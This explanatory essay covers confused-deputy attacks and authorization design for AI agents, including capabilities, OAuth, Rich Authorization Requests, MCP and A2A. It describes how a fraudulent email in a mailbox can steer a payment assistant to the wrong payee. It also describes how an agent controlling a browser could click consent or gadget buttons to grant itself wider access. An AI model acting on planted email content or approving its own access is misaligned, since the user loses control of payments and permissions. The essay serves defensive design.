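When the assistant sends Dana's bank an account number, the bank can check whether Dana may pay that account, but not who supplied the number. In a capability system, a program needs a capability to use a resource, and naming the resource isn't enough. A capability both identifies the resource and gives permission to use it, and the program has to get it from someone who already has it. If the assistant's only capability is one that Dana created by picking the plumber, the assistant can pay only the plumber.

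The best-known argument for building systems this way comes from an accident with a compiler in about 1977.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler, which translated programs into a form the machine could run, was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could give it the name of a file for optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also had it collect statistics on which language features customers used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

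SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The compiler had the licence, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare's programmers added the licence. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to SYSX. A rule against BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The operating system's rules were already hard to follow. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

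Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Customers lent the compiler their own authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. It should have used the licence only for the statistics and the customer's authority only for the debugging output, but it had "no way of expressing these intents". Its request to the operating system included a file name but didn't specify which authority applied, so either one was enough. This is called ambient authority. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that the program making the request doesn't specify what authority to use, and its surroundings automatically add all the authority that might be relevant.

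Tymshare first tried to keep the two apart with a new system call that let a program "switch hats". A compiler wearing the customer's hat would have failed to open BILL. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the call covered only access to files, not other kinds of authority.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT, and each customer would give it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. A customer who couldn't write to BILL would have no capability to give the compiler for that file. Typing the file's name wouldn't help, because a name alone doesn't open a file.

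*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller and colleagues, 2003) describes this as combining designation, which means picking out a resource, with the authority to use it. Access control lists separate the two. Alan Karp, who works on access control for agents, bases his definition of a confused deputy on that separation. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, he writes that such a deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". He complains that people working on AI agent safety often mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy and try to solve it by cleaning up inputs or trimming permissions. Trimming permissions does limit the damage. If Tymshare's licence had covered only STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics.

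### From a click to a permission

Users already make choices that a system can turn into capabilities. When an application needs a file, the operating system can show the user's files in its own window, let the user pick one, and give the application access to that file alone. The user had to choose a file anyway, so granting permission takes no extra step.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other things a user owns. At the time, Android applications listed the permissions they wanted at installation and kept them permanently, while iPhones interrupted users with prompts, which people learn to ignore. The paper instead proposed the access control gadget, a button that belongs to the system but appears inside an application's window. When the user presses the camera gadget in a photo application,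 a trusted program called a resource monitor takes a picture and passes it to the application. The application receives that one picture but no control of the camera, so it can't photograph something else later.

Their picker for documents and photos similarly keeps access narrow. Each application that stores content shows its own items inside the picker's window. The chosen item goes directly from that application to the one that requested it, and the picker never has access to the item.

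The click has to come from the user, and the user has to see what it will do. Roesner and colleagues built a prototype that enforces several conditions:

- An application can't change how the gadget looks, beyond options such as size and colour that the resource monitor offers.
- The gadget is opaque and fully visible. If anything covers part of it, the system greys it out and stops accepting clicks.
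- It has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't make it appear just as the user is about to click there.
- The click comes from a physical device. No application can generate input for another, and the system controls the cursor.
- The gadget belongs to the outermost application on the screen, unless that application has allowed something embedded in it, such as an advertisement, to show gadgets too.

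An application can draw a fake gadget, but pressing it grants nothing.

Roesner and colleagues reviewed 631 publicly known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that concerned access to users' own resources. They judged from the bug reports that the design would prevent 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox, but did not test this by attacking the prototype. Six of the eight remaining Chrome flaws involved harmful content that the user had moved between applications, for example by copying and pasting text that contained a script. A check on the click would not block this, because the user did choose to paste.

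They also examined 100 popular Android applications and found that 62% of 143 uses of a resource followed directly from something the user did. Only five applications needed full permanent access. Their design also fits what people expect. Most of the 186 people in one survey thought that an application couldn't use a resource such as the camera until they pressed the relevant button. In an earlier survey of 139 people, over 40% believed, wrongly, that applications could read the clipboard only when the user pasted.

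Permission matches the user's choice most closely when access is for a single use. If the user allows longer access, such as for navigation, the resource monitor adds the application to an access control list, and the application can then use the resource at any time until the session ends. A malicious application can also mislead the user about the purpose of a click, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a noughts and crosses game whose circles are really location gadgets.

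Agents make the condition about physical devices harder to meet. Some agents operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing, and the prototype prevents applications from doing this to one another. If a system accepted an agent's clicks as the user's, the agent could press every gadget itself. Dana would therefore need to choose the payee on a trusted surface, meaning a screen or device that the agent doesn't control. Her bank's app could list the people she pays. Once she picked the plumber, the app could issue the assistant a capability to pay him once, up to £180.

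### Why a list of permitted users can't settle the matter

Hardy's story could be taken as an account of one badly designed operating system. *ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) makes the more general claim that access control lists (ACLs) can't give correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them. The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

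1. A check based on an access control list looks at who sent a request and which resource it names.
2. When several parties work together, the sender often has to name a resource that someone else told it about.
3. The request doesn't record who supplied the name.
4. Whether the request should succeed can depend on who supplied it.
5. The check must therefore treat some legitimate and illegitimate requests alike.

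In a message to a web-standards mailing list, Close (2009) describes a photo site and a printing site that both use the same storage service. The photo site asks the printing site to start a job. The printing site creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy a photo to that address. But a dishonest printing site could reply with the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site would send the same kind of request, and the storage service would accept it because the photo site has permission to write to that address. The copy would overwrite the user's other photo, which the printing site had no permission to do itself.

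Ian Hickson objected that the photo site's mistake was simply to trust input from a potentially hostile source. Close asked what check the site should have made. It could have compared the address with a list of its own photos, but then every site would have to keep track of everything it may write to and decide which of those things others may name. Tymshare's compiler would have needed the same kind of list.

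Close's solution is to put a long, unguessable secret in each address and treat having the address as permission. The printing site can then pass on the address of the file it created, but it can't refer to a photo whose address it doesn't have. The messages between the sites keep the same format, and the photo site doesn't need to check anything else.

The same weakness can expose private data. In another example, Close (2010) describes a dishonest storage service. When a client asks where to find a file, the service answers with the address of something that only the client can read. The client then fetches the contents and hands them to the service.

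Web browsers are in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. When Dana logs in to her bank, the bank gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. The browser attaches the cookie to its requests to the bank, even when a page from another site caused the request. Cross-site request forgery exploits this by having a hostile page make the browser send a request that Dana never made. In clickjacking, Dana clicks on what looks like part of a game, but her click lands on an invisible button from her bank's site. Waterken treats the two attacks as the same flaw, because neither request shows whether it came from the user or from the page she was visiting.

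Websites commonly prevent request forgery by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms. A page from another site doesn't have the secret, so it can't produce a request that the server will accept. The secret works like a capability, and Waterken recommends also putting one in the address of any page with sensitive buttons, so that hostile sites can't display the page. Roesner and colleagues wanted untrusted applications to show such buttons, so they couldn't rely on hiding them and needed rules about visibility and timing.

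Close's conclusion follows if the check uses only the sender and the name of the resource. The premise most open to challenge is that the request doesn't record who supplied the name, since a designer could add that information. CORS, a standard web developers were debating in 2009, has browsers label a request with the site whose page sent it. Miller (2009) objected that this "merely postpones" the problem by one level. In the printing example, the label would correctly identify the photo site but wouldn't show that the address came from the printing site. A more elaborate policy doesn't help if that information is missing. Karp makes this point about software that evaluates complex access rules, which receives a legitimate request from the deputy but can't detect that someone else chose the target.

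Capabilities can also lose their advantage if they cover too much. Close (2009) acknowledged that poor application design could undo the protection, and advised against permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request". A permission should instead name the one resource it applies to. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains why. If Alice receives a single permission to query several databases, each of her requests must identify the database separately, so designation is again separate from authority. The draft recommends that she first derive a narrower permission for that one database, a step called attenuation.

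Dana's original bank token lets the assistant pay anyone, which is an extreme case of the broad permission Close warns about. If Dana replaced it with a capability for the plumber's account, the assistant could not pay a new payee introduced by an email.

### Attacks that capabilities don't prevent

Even narrow capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved this using a small programming language. Each storage location in the language has an owner, and the attacker can insert any code at one point in the program. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

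- The location ends up with the same contents whatever code the attacker inserts.
- The attacker could have written those contents there directly.

Hardy's compiler fails both tests for the billing file. Capabilities solve that case because the attacker can't pass the compiler a capability that the attacker doesn't have. But consider a deputy that runs this line:

`if A then H := 41 else H := 42`

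The attacker can set A but can't write to H. The deputy has its own capability to H and uses it as its programmer intended, without receiving any capability from the attacker. The attacker still decides whether H contains 41 or 42. Both conditions fail, so this is a confused deputy attack.

Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, whereas the customer in Hardy's case named the file explicitly. In another of their examples, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. They compare this to SQL injection, in which someone's input to a website corrupts a database through the web server.

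Rajani and colleagues' proof also shows that capabilities are enough to prevent confused deputy attacks when neither the deputy's code nor the computer's memory initially contains a capability to write to anything that the attacker wants to change but can't. In practice, the deputy must start with nothing worth misusing, so a payment agent that met this condition couldn't pay anyone. They acknowledge that the condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

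But some influence is legitimate. A customer of a pay-per-use compiler affects the bill by submitting a longer program, and the compiler's owner wants that. Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark such code as "endorsed", which exempts it from the definition. Endorsement records a programmer's judgment that the influence is acceptable, and the proof doesn't test that judgment.

They propose tracking provenance to prevent more attacks. Their simpler method labels each value with the least trusted source of the data used to compute it. The system blocks the program from writing a value to a location if the value's label is less trusted than the location's owner. This stops the attack in which the deputy copies the attacker's value, but not the attack on H, because the numbers 41 and 42 both come from the deputy's own code.

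The fuller method also labels the path the program takes. After the program has used A to choose a branch, everything it writes within that branch carries A's label as well. For code that isn't endorsed, the system allows a write to location *r* only if

*ℓᵣ ⊓ ℓᵥ ⊓ pc ≥ O(r)*

Here *ℓᵣ* is the label on the reference to the location, *ℓᵥ* is the label on the value, *pc* is the label on the path, and *O(r)* is the location's owner. The symbol ⊓ combines the labels into one that is no more trusted than any of them. Rajani and colleagues prove that this rule prevents every confused deputy attack, as they define it, whatever capabilities the deputy starts with.

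| What the attacker controls | Access control list | Capabilities | Tracking of copied data | Tracking of copied data and branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which file the deputy writes to | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A value that the deputy copies | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Which branch the deputy takes | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped |

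The fuller method is slower and blocks some harmless programs. For example, it stops a program that runs the same line of code with no attacker present, because a less trusted value affects a more trusted location.

### Dana's two payees

Suppose Dana has picked the plumber and a roofer in her bank's app, and the assistant has a capability to pay each of them. She asks it to pay the plumber's March invoice. The assistant finds an email in her mailbox that falsely claims the roofer now collects the plumber's bills. It relies on the email and pays the roofer. The bank receives a valid capability for an account that Dana chose herself, so it has no reason to refuse.

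This is the attack on H with two payees instead of the two numbers. The assistant had two genuine capabilities, and the email only affected which one it used. The email didn't provide an account number or any authority to pay.

The capabilities still stop the assistant from sending money to an account that Dana never picked, so the fake invoice with a new account number would fail. If each capability also allows only one payment of up to £180, she can't lose more than that to the roofer. She could leave the assistant no choice of payee by giving it only the plumber's capability for this task. But someone would have to know in advance what the task requires, and Bucci and colleagues point out that an agent works this out as it goes along.

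Full provenance tracking would have blocked both the payment to the roofer and the correct payment to the plumber. The assistant has to read the plumber's email to find the amount, so a cautious system would have to label any payment the assistant then proposes as influenced by strangers. Endorsing the assistant's choice of payee would let both payments through, because the system no longer checks what influenced an endorsed choice.

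## What does an OAuth grant record about the user's wishes?

Dana's assistant can pay anyone because she once connected it to her bank through OAuth, the usual standard for giving one company's software access to a person's account at another. Before OAuth, people shared their passwords with the software, as Richer recounts in the 2026 talk *On Beyond OAuth*. The service couldn't tell the program from the person, and the program could do everything the person could. OAuth, whose first public draft appeared in December 2007, replaced the shared password with a token that represents a specific combination of user and software.

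### Who writes each part of the grant

OAuth has its own names for the parties. Dana is the resource owner and the assistant's software is the client. The bank runs an authorization server, which logs her in and records what she approves, and a resource server, which holds her account and makes payments. The standard procedure, the authorization code flow, has six steps:

1. The client writes the request. It sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with its own identifier, an address for the reply and the scopes it wants. A scope is a short label for a kind of access, such as `payments.write`, and the bank decides in advance which labels exist.
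2. The authorization server writes the consent screen. It turns the scopes into a sentence such as "Allow Assistant to make payments from your account?"
3. Dana clicks "Allow" or "Deny".
4. If she allows it, the authorization server writes a single-use code and sends it through her browser to the reply address.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. The authorization server writes the token and decides when it expires.
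6. The client writes each later request and attaches the token. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, is still in date and covers this kind of request.

Dana only logs in and clicks once. The assistant's developer chose the scopes, probably before she had hired the plumber. Agent developers have a reason to request broad access, because they can't predict what users will want done. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), agents request permission for everything they might do. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets users decline some scopes and approve the rest, but only the scopes that the developer has marked as optional.

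A valid token proves that someone who was logged in to Dana's account approved this client for this class of access until a stated time. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a valid token doesn't prove that the client is the one using it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an extension, DPoP, that ties the token to a secret key the client keeps, so a thief would need the key as well.

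An access token that works today may depend on approval Dana gave several weeks ago. The token itself may last only an hour, but the client often receives a refresh token with it, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.

The token doesn't record the task, Dana's reason for approving it or the particular invoice she has in mind, and it doesn't normally contain the sentence she read on the consent screen. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls for services to keep a lasting record of each grant, with the person's identity, the exact scopes, the time and the policy then in force. An auditor could use that record to answer "What did the human actually authorize?", but it would contain only what the consent screen covered.

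Their main example shows how little an OAuth grant can record about what the user wants. On Monday, Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. It checks her calendar and the weather, compares parks, and on Tuesday afternoon asks for permission to book one. The consent screen lists scopes for booking parks and writing to her calendar, but doesn't mention the picnic. Alice might want to know which park the assistant chose and whether there is a fee, but she can only grant or deny the request. OAuth's designers expected users to approve a request moments after starting the task themselves, so they could rely on users to remember the context.

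If Alice had earlier given the assistant a broader grant that covered booking parks, she would not have seen the confusing screen. But the assistant could then book a park without any screen appearing, even if the booking was expensive and she couldn't cancel it.

### One reply and permission to send any email

Suppose Dana's plumber emails to ask whether he can come on Thursday at ten, and she tells the assistant, "Reply that Thursday is fine." When she connected it to her mail service in the spring, she gave it permission on the consent screen to "send email on your behalf".

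| | What Dana wants | What the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The plumber | Any address |
| Content | Thursday is fine | Any text, with any attachment |
| Number of emails | One | As many as the mail service lets an account send |
| Conversation | The plumber's question | Any conversation, or a new one |
| Time | Now | Whenever the client has a valid token |

The mail service accepts the reply because sending email is within the scope. For the same reason, it would accept an email that sent Dana's bank statements to a stranger, or a reply that told the plumber Friday was fine. If she complained about either message, the service could show that she had approved the client, even though she had never wanted that message sent.

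A narrower scope would help a little. The service could offer one that covered only replies, and the bank statements could then go only to someone who had already written to her. But anyone can write to her, and the scope would still allow any content in any reply. To match her wish exactly, the service would need a scope for one reply to one person on one subject, and the developer would have had to request it in the spring.

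The grant is some evidence of what Dana wants. If she had allowed the assistant only to read her email, the service would rightly refuse to send anything. Her approval also distinguishes the assistant from software she has never heard of. But it is no more evidence that she wants to send the reply about Thursday than that she wants to send any other email the assistant might write.

### A request that names the payee and the amount

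Scopes work for requests such as reading someone's profile, but they can't express "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". This is the example that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell give in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard also known as RFC 9396. It adds a field named `authorization_details`, in which the client describes the access it wants in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Adapted from their payment example, a request for Dana's payment could look like this:

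```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "180.00"},
  "creditorName": "Dana's plumber",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "GB00TEST00000012345678"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "March invoice"
}
```

The bank defines which fields a payment request must have. Its authorization server has to reject a request that has an unknown type, has an unknown field or lacks a required one. If the request is valid, the server asks Dana to approve its contents and ties the token to what she granted. When the assistant uses the token, the resource server can refuse a payment she didn't approve, such as one to the electricity company or one of £1,800 to the plumber.

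This is far better evidence than Dana's original grant, because it shows that she approved a particular payment. It resembles the capability she created by picking the plumber in her bank's app, except that there she chose from payees the bank already knew, and here she answers a request that the client wrote.

The client also fills in the fields, and the assistant would still copy the account number and the amount from the email. The authorization server can check that the account number has the right format, but not that it belongs to the plumber. The client supplies the payee's name too, so a fraudulent invoice could put the plumber's name on the consent screen next to someone else's account number. If the bank looked up the account holder's name and showed that instead, Dana might notice that it wasn't the plumber's.

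*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would let a resource server that refuses a request return the authorization details the client should ask for. The client would no longer have to guess the bank's format, but the bank would still get the plumber's account number from the assistant rather than from an independent source.

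Software can also derive permissions from the user's request. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a blog post by Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, describes a method in which software asks a language model which tools a task needs, lets the agent use only those tools, and deletes the permission when the task ends. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", the model returns one calendar function, so an attempt to send a chat message fails. Auth0 acknowledges that inferring what a user meant to authorize from what she says is an unsolved problem.

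In the structured format, a request that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data covers every combination, including permission to change the contacts. A client that needs only to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate objects. Services also have no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another, because each service defines what its own fields mean. "Write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. A general-purpose gateway therefore can't reliably tell whether a new request stays within what Dana approved before.

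Chen and colleagues object that the format requires the client to know the values when it makes the request, whereas an agent often discovers them as it works. Dana's assistant could read the invoice before asking, but Dana would then have to approve every payment separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that the user instead approve a budget, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles. The server would check the agent's later requests against it. The user would then set the limit but never see the final shop or price.

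### Real approvals of someone else's request

In the examples so far, Dana has approved requests from a client she chose. Several kinds of attack misdirect her approval, and OAuth defends best against those that interfere with the reply.

In the simplest attack, an attacker changes the reply address so the authorization server sends the code to the wrong place. RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires servers to check that the address exactly matches one the client registered, with a small exception for software on the user's device.

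An attacker can also forge a reply. Suppose a hostile page makes Dana's browser deliver a code from the attacker's account to her assistant. The assistant might then connect to the attacker's account and store her documents there. To prevent this, the client puts an unpredictable value, called `state`, in the original request and remembers it for that browser session. The server returns this value with the code, and the client discards any reply whose `state` doesn't match the one it remembered.

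PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, protects the code itself. Before it sends Dana to the bank, the client generates a random secret, the verifier, and computes

*challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))*

SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, and BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The client sends the challenge in its first request and the verifier when it exchanges the code for a token. The server then repeats the calculation. Someone who intercepts the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier, so they can't use the code.

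Together, `state` and PKCE tie the reply to the session and the client that began the request. They can't establish that Dana had any reason to want that request. In consent phishing, the attacker registers their own client and persuades her to open a genuine consent screen. She logs in to the real server and clicks "Allow", and the server sends the code to the attacker's registered address. Every check succeeds because the attacker's software is the client that made the request.

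This happened on a large scale in May 2017, when a worm spread through Gmail with invitations to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real consent screen, where an application falsely named "Google Docs" requested access to the user's email and contacts. Google stopped the worm within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which was still possibly as many as a million people.

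Device-code phishing exploits a version of OAuth for televisions and other devices that are awkward to type on. The device shows a short code, which the user enters on a phone or laptop before approving access. An attacker can start such a request and get someone else to enter the code. The victim approves the request on the real website, but the token goes to the attacker. The `state` check can't catch this because no reply returns to the victim's browser.

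Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2372 had been doing this since August 2024, against targets including governments and companies in several regions. It advised organisations to block device-code logins wherever possible. The IETF was also preparing guidance on approvals that begin on one device and finish on another, and IETF (2025) minutes from November list it among the drafts nearing completion. One proposed defence is to check that the two devices are near each other, which makes it harder to start a request from another country. The IETF is also updating its general OAuth guidance to cover threats discovered since the last edition.

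Agents make such attacks harder to recognise. Alice receives a request to book a park a day after she mentioned the picnic, and Chen and colleagues point out that she might not be able to tell it from sophisticated phishing. They propose a standard way for the agent to give its reason, such as "This is for the picnic you requested on Monday". This would help Alice understand a legitimate request, but it would help her reject a phishing request only if someone other than the client vouched for the reason, since a phishing application can also write a plausible one.

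They also warn that an agent can click "Approve" itself, just as it could click an access control gadget. An assistant that controls Dana's browser could grant its own request for wider access. Chen and colleagues recommend approvals that an agent can't imitate, such as a confirmation on the user's phone or a fingerprint scan.

### The working group's dispute over agents

OAuth's designers assumed that developers would register their software with a service before anyone used it, and would learn from the documentation which scopes they needed. Richer's blog post on these assumptions, *OAuth for Open World Ecosystems*, argues that the dangers were easier to study because the parties were known and limited in number. An agent, by contrast, may first encounter a service while it is working, and may create more agents to help it. Richer says nobody can fully predict the resulting chain of calls.

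The IETF's OAuth working group discussed the problem at a meeting on 1 June 2026. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than one person could read. By August, Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) had cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the group on all subjects.

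Dick Hardt, who edited *OAuth 2.0* (2012), took the most radical position at the meeting, arguing that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. Hardt proposed a new protocol, AAuth, which then had three deployments and four more on the way. Hardt still thought that small extensions to OAuth were useful and that people whose needs it already met should keep using it.

Pieter Kasselman wanted to separate the fixes companies need now for their existing OAuth systems from replacing the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. The same day, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) published a new version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, whose authors include engineers at Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. The document applies and extends existing standards and defines no new protocol.

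Others thought the group was choosing solutions too early. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem and were using different words for the same thing. Fletcher asked for a better way to represent agents in tokens when one party acts for another, and thought auditing was a gap. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the chairs, prioritized documents the group had already adopted and wanted to see that people were willing to deploy anything new. Shekh-Yusef suggested that the group could discuss AAuth first and decide later whether it belonged there.

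Past experience supports Kasselman's approach in the short term. Richer worked on GNAP, an earlier attempt to redesign OAuth without keeping it compatible with existing systems, and reports that few people deployed it. Some of its ideas, including the one behind Rich Authorization Requests, reached users only after they were added to OAuth. Richer concludes that OAuth "was not meant to solve any of these problems" but is solving them anyway. This is good evidence that a clean redesign can fail to attract users, but weaker evidence that extending OAuth will be enough, because neither GNAP nor the older versions of OAuth had to deal with agents on today's scale.

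Much of the June discussion was about how to handle the drafts, and little of it concerned the user's wishes. Fletcher sorted the 32 drafts into delegation, agent identity, discovery, auditing and a miscellaneous group. The Secure Intent Protocol, the only title in the minutes that mentions intent, was in the miscellaneous group.

The IETF's leadership approved the group's new charter on 4 June. The charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), commits the group to new mechanisms or extensions for the "authorization of automated agents working on behalf of users". An earlier wording referred to chains of identity and authorization. In a mailing-list exchange with Shekh-Yusef (2026), Mohamad Khalil Yossif welcomed the change because it added the user's authorization of an agent's actions, which Yossif considers the harder problem.

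By December there were two protocols named AAuth. Flanagan reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) that Hardt's protocol had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White had proposed the other as an extension of OAuth. Flanagan also lists what an agent authorization system might need, starting with what the agent is trying to accomplish, for whom and within what limits.

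## What do agent protocols carry of the user's request?

When Dana's assistant presents its OAuth token to the bank, the sentence she typed stays in the assistant's runtime. OAuth lets each service define the content of later requests. Agent protocols define that content themselves, so they could include what the user asked for, but the two best-known ones don't include it in a form the recipient can check.

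### What a tool server learns through MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an agent's runtime that calls them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that the main MCP software development kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. Suppose Dana's bank runs an MCP server with a tool for making payments.

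The bank identifies the caller through OAuth, following the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification. The client's first request has no token, so the bank's server rejects it and returns information for finding the authorization server. Once Dana has approved the access, the client attaches its token to every request. The bank's server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens issued for other services. The bank then knows whose account the assistant is using and which scopes Dana approved, relying on an authorization server it trusts. But authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own computer normally gets its credentials from its environment instead.

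Clients that follow the specification tend to collect scopes over time. If the bank's server doesn't name the scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list, which should contain only the basics. When a later task needs another scope, the client requests it along with all the scopes it requested before, to avoid losing any. If Dana lets the assistant set up a standing order in May, it may still have that permission when it pays the plumber's next invoice.

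For the £180 payment, the main part of the client's message could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payee_account": "GB00TEST00000012345678",
      "amount": "180.00",
      "currency": "GBP"
    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool and wrote the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines no field for the user's request. Each server defines the inputs of its own tools, so the bank could add one called `user_request`, but the model would fill it in. If a fraudulent invoice had misled the model, it could supply a request that matched the arguments, and the bank could not check it.

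The specification also recommends that clients show users the inputs of a call before sending it and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. The call is the same whether or not the client does this, so the bank can't tell whether the user saw the inputs or confirmed the operation.

Tool calls often contain identifiers that look a little like capabilities. For example, a shop's server can return an identifier for a new shopping basket, which the model sends back with each item it adds. The specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check on every call that the caller may use the basket. This check stops a stranger who learns the identifier from using it. But like the operating system in Hardy's story, the shop can't tell who chose the basket, only that Dana's assistant may use it.

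### How a server can question the user

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) provides two ways for a server to get more certainty by asking the user a question.

In form mode, the bank answers the tool call with a message, such as "Pay £180 to this account?", and a list of fields to fill in. The client displays them, and Dana can accept, decline or close the form. The client then repeats the call with her answer attached. The bank can't verify that the answer came from Dana, because the reply contains nothing that only she could have produced. A faulty client could return "accept" without showing her the form. Even if the client works correctly, an accepted form may not show whether Dana chose an amount or left a default unchanged, because the bank may suggest default values, which clients should fill in beforehand.

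In URL mode, the bank sends a web address instead. The client has to show Dana the full address, get her consent before opening it, and open it in a way that hides the page and her answers from the client and the model. She answers on the bank's own page, so the bank no longer depends on the client to report her answers. The client's "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page. Servers must use URL mode for passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets.

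An attacker can misuse such an address much like a device code, by getting someone else to open it. The server therefore has to confirm that the person who opens it is the one whose client started the request, for example by checking that the browser's logged-in account matches the account the token belongs to.

URL mode gives the bank good evidence of how Dana answered its question, but the bank still doesn't learn what she asked the assistant to do. If she meant a different invoice, she has to notice the mistake herself.

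*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists five priorities for coming releases, and the user's request isn't one of them. The priorities are agent identity and security for businesses, messaging for agents, transport, the protocol's basic building blocks, and developers' tools.

### What one agent tells another

Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to other agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Suppose Dana's assistant asks the plumbing company's agent to correct an invoice. The assistant first reads that agent's "card", a file that lists what the agent can do and how callers should authenticate. It then sends a message containing text, files or structured data.

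The text of an A2A message could include Dana's exact words, so the receiving agent can learn more from it than from an MCP tool call. But the assistant writes the message, and the plumbing company has only the assistant's word that Dana said any of it. A careless developer could also misread the message's role, which is either "user" or "agent". "User" refers to the calling side, so a message from Dana's assistant has the role "user" even if Dana never saw it.

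The assistant's credentials travel separately, in the headers of the web request. They can show the company which program is calling and perhaps for which customer, but not that the customer wrote the text. If the company's agent needs more information, it can pause the task and ask for it, but the answer again comes through Dana's assistant.

### From "something cheap" to a $50 limit

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, propose giving the receiving side better evidence. In their design, the OAuth token includes a signed record of what the user saw and how the user responded. Liu and Zhu work at Alibaba, and Krishnan works at Cisco. Their example involves an online shop:

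1. The user types "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night".
2. The agent interprets the message and writes a rule in Rego, a language for access policies.
3. The agent signs a proposal that contains the rule, credentials for the user and the agent, and details such as the user's language. It sends the proposal directly to the shop's authorization server.
4. The server checks the proposal and shows the user a sentence: "Add items under $50 to cart during the Nov 11 promotion". A note adds that the permission is valid until 23:59.
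5. The user clicks to approve.
6. The server stores the rule and issues a token that refers to it. The token's `evidence` field contains the displayed sentence, the type of action (a button click), the time and details of the session. The server signs this record.
7. The agent sends the token with its request, and the shop's resource server applies the rule.

The rule itself is very short:

`allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }`

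Comparing the three versions shows how much changes between the message and the rule.

| What the user typed | What the server displayed | What the shop enforces |
|---|---|---|
| "Add … to cart" | Add to cart | Nothing about carts |
| "something" | "items" | No limit on the number of items |
| "cheap" | Under $50 | $50 or less per transaction |
| "on Nov 11 night" | During the promotion, until 23:59 | From the user's click until 23:59 |

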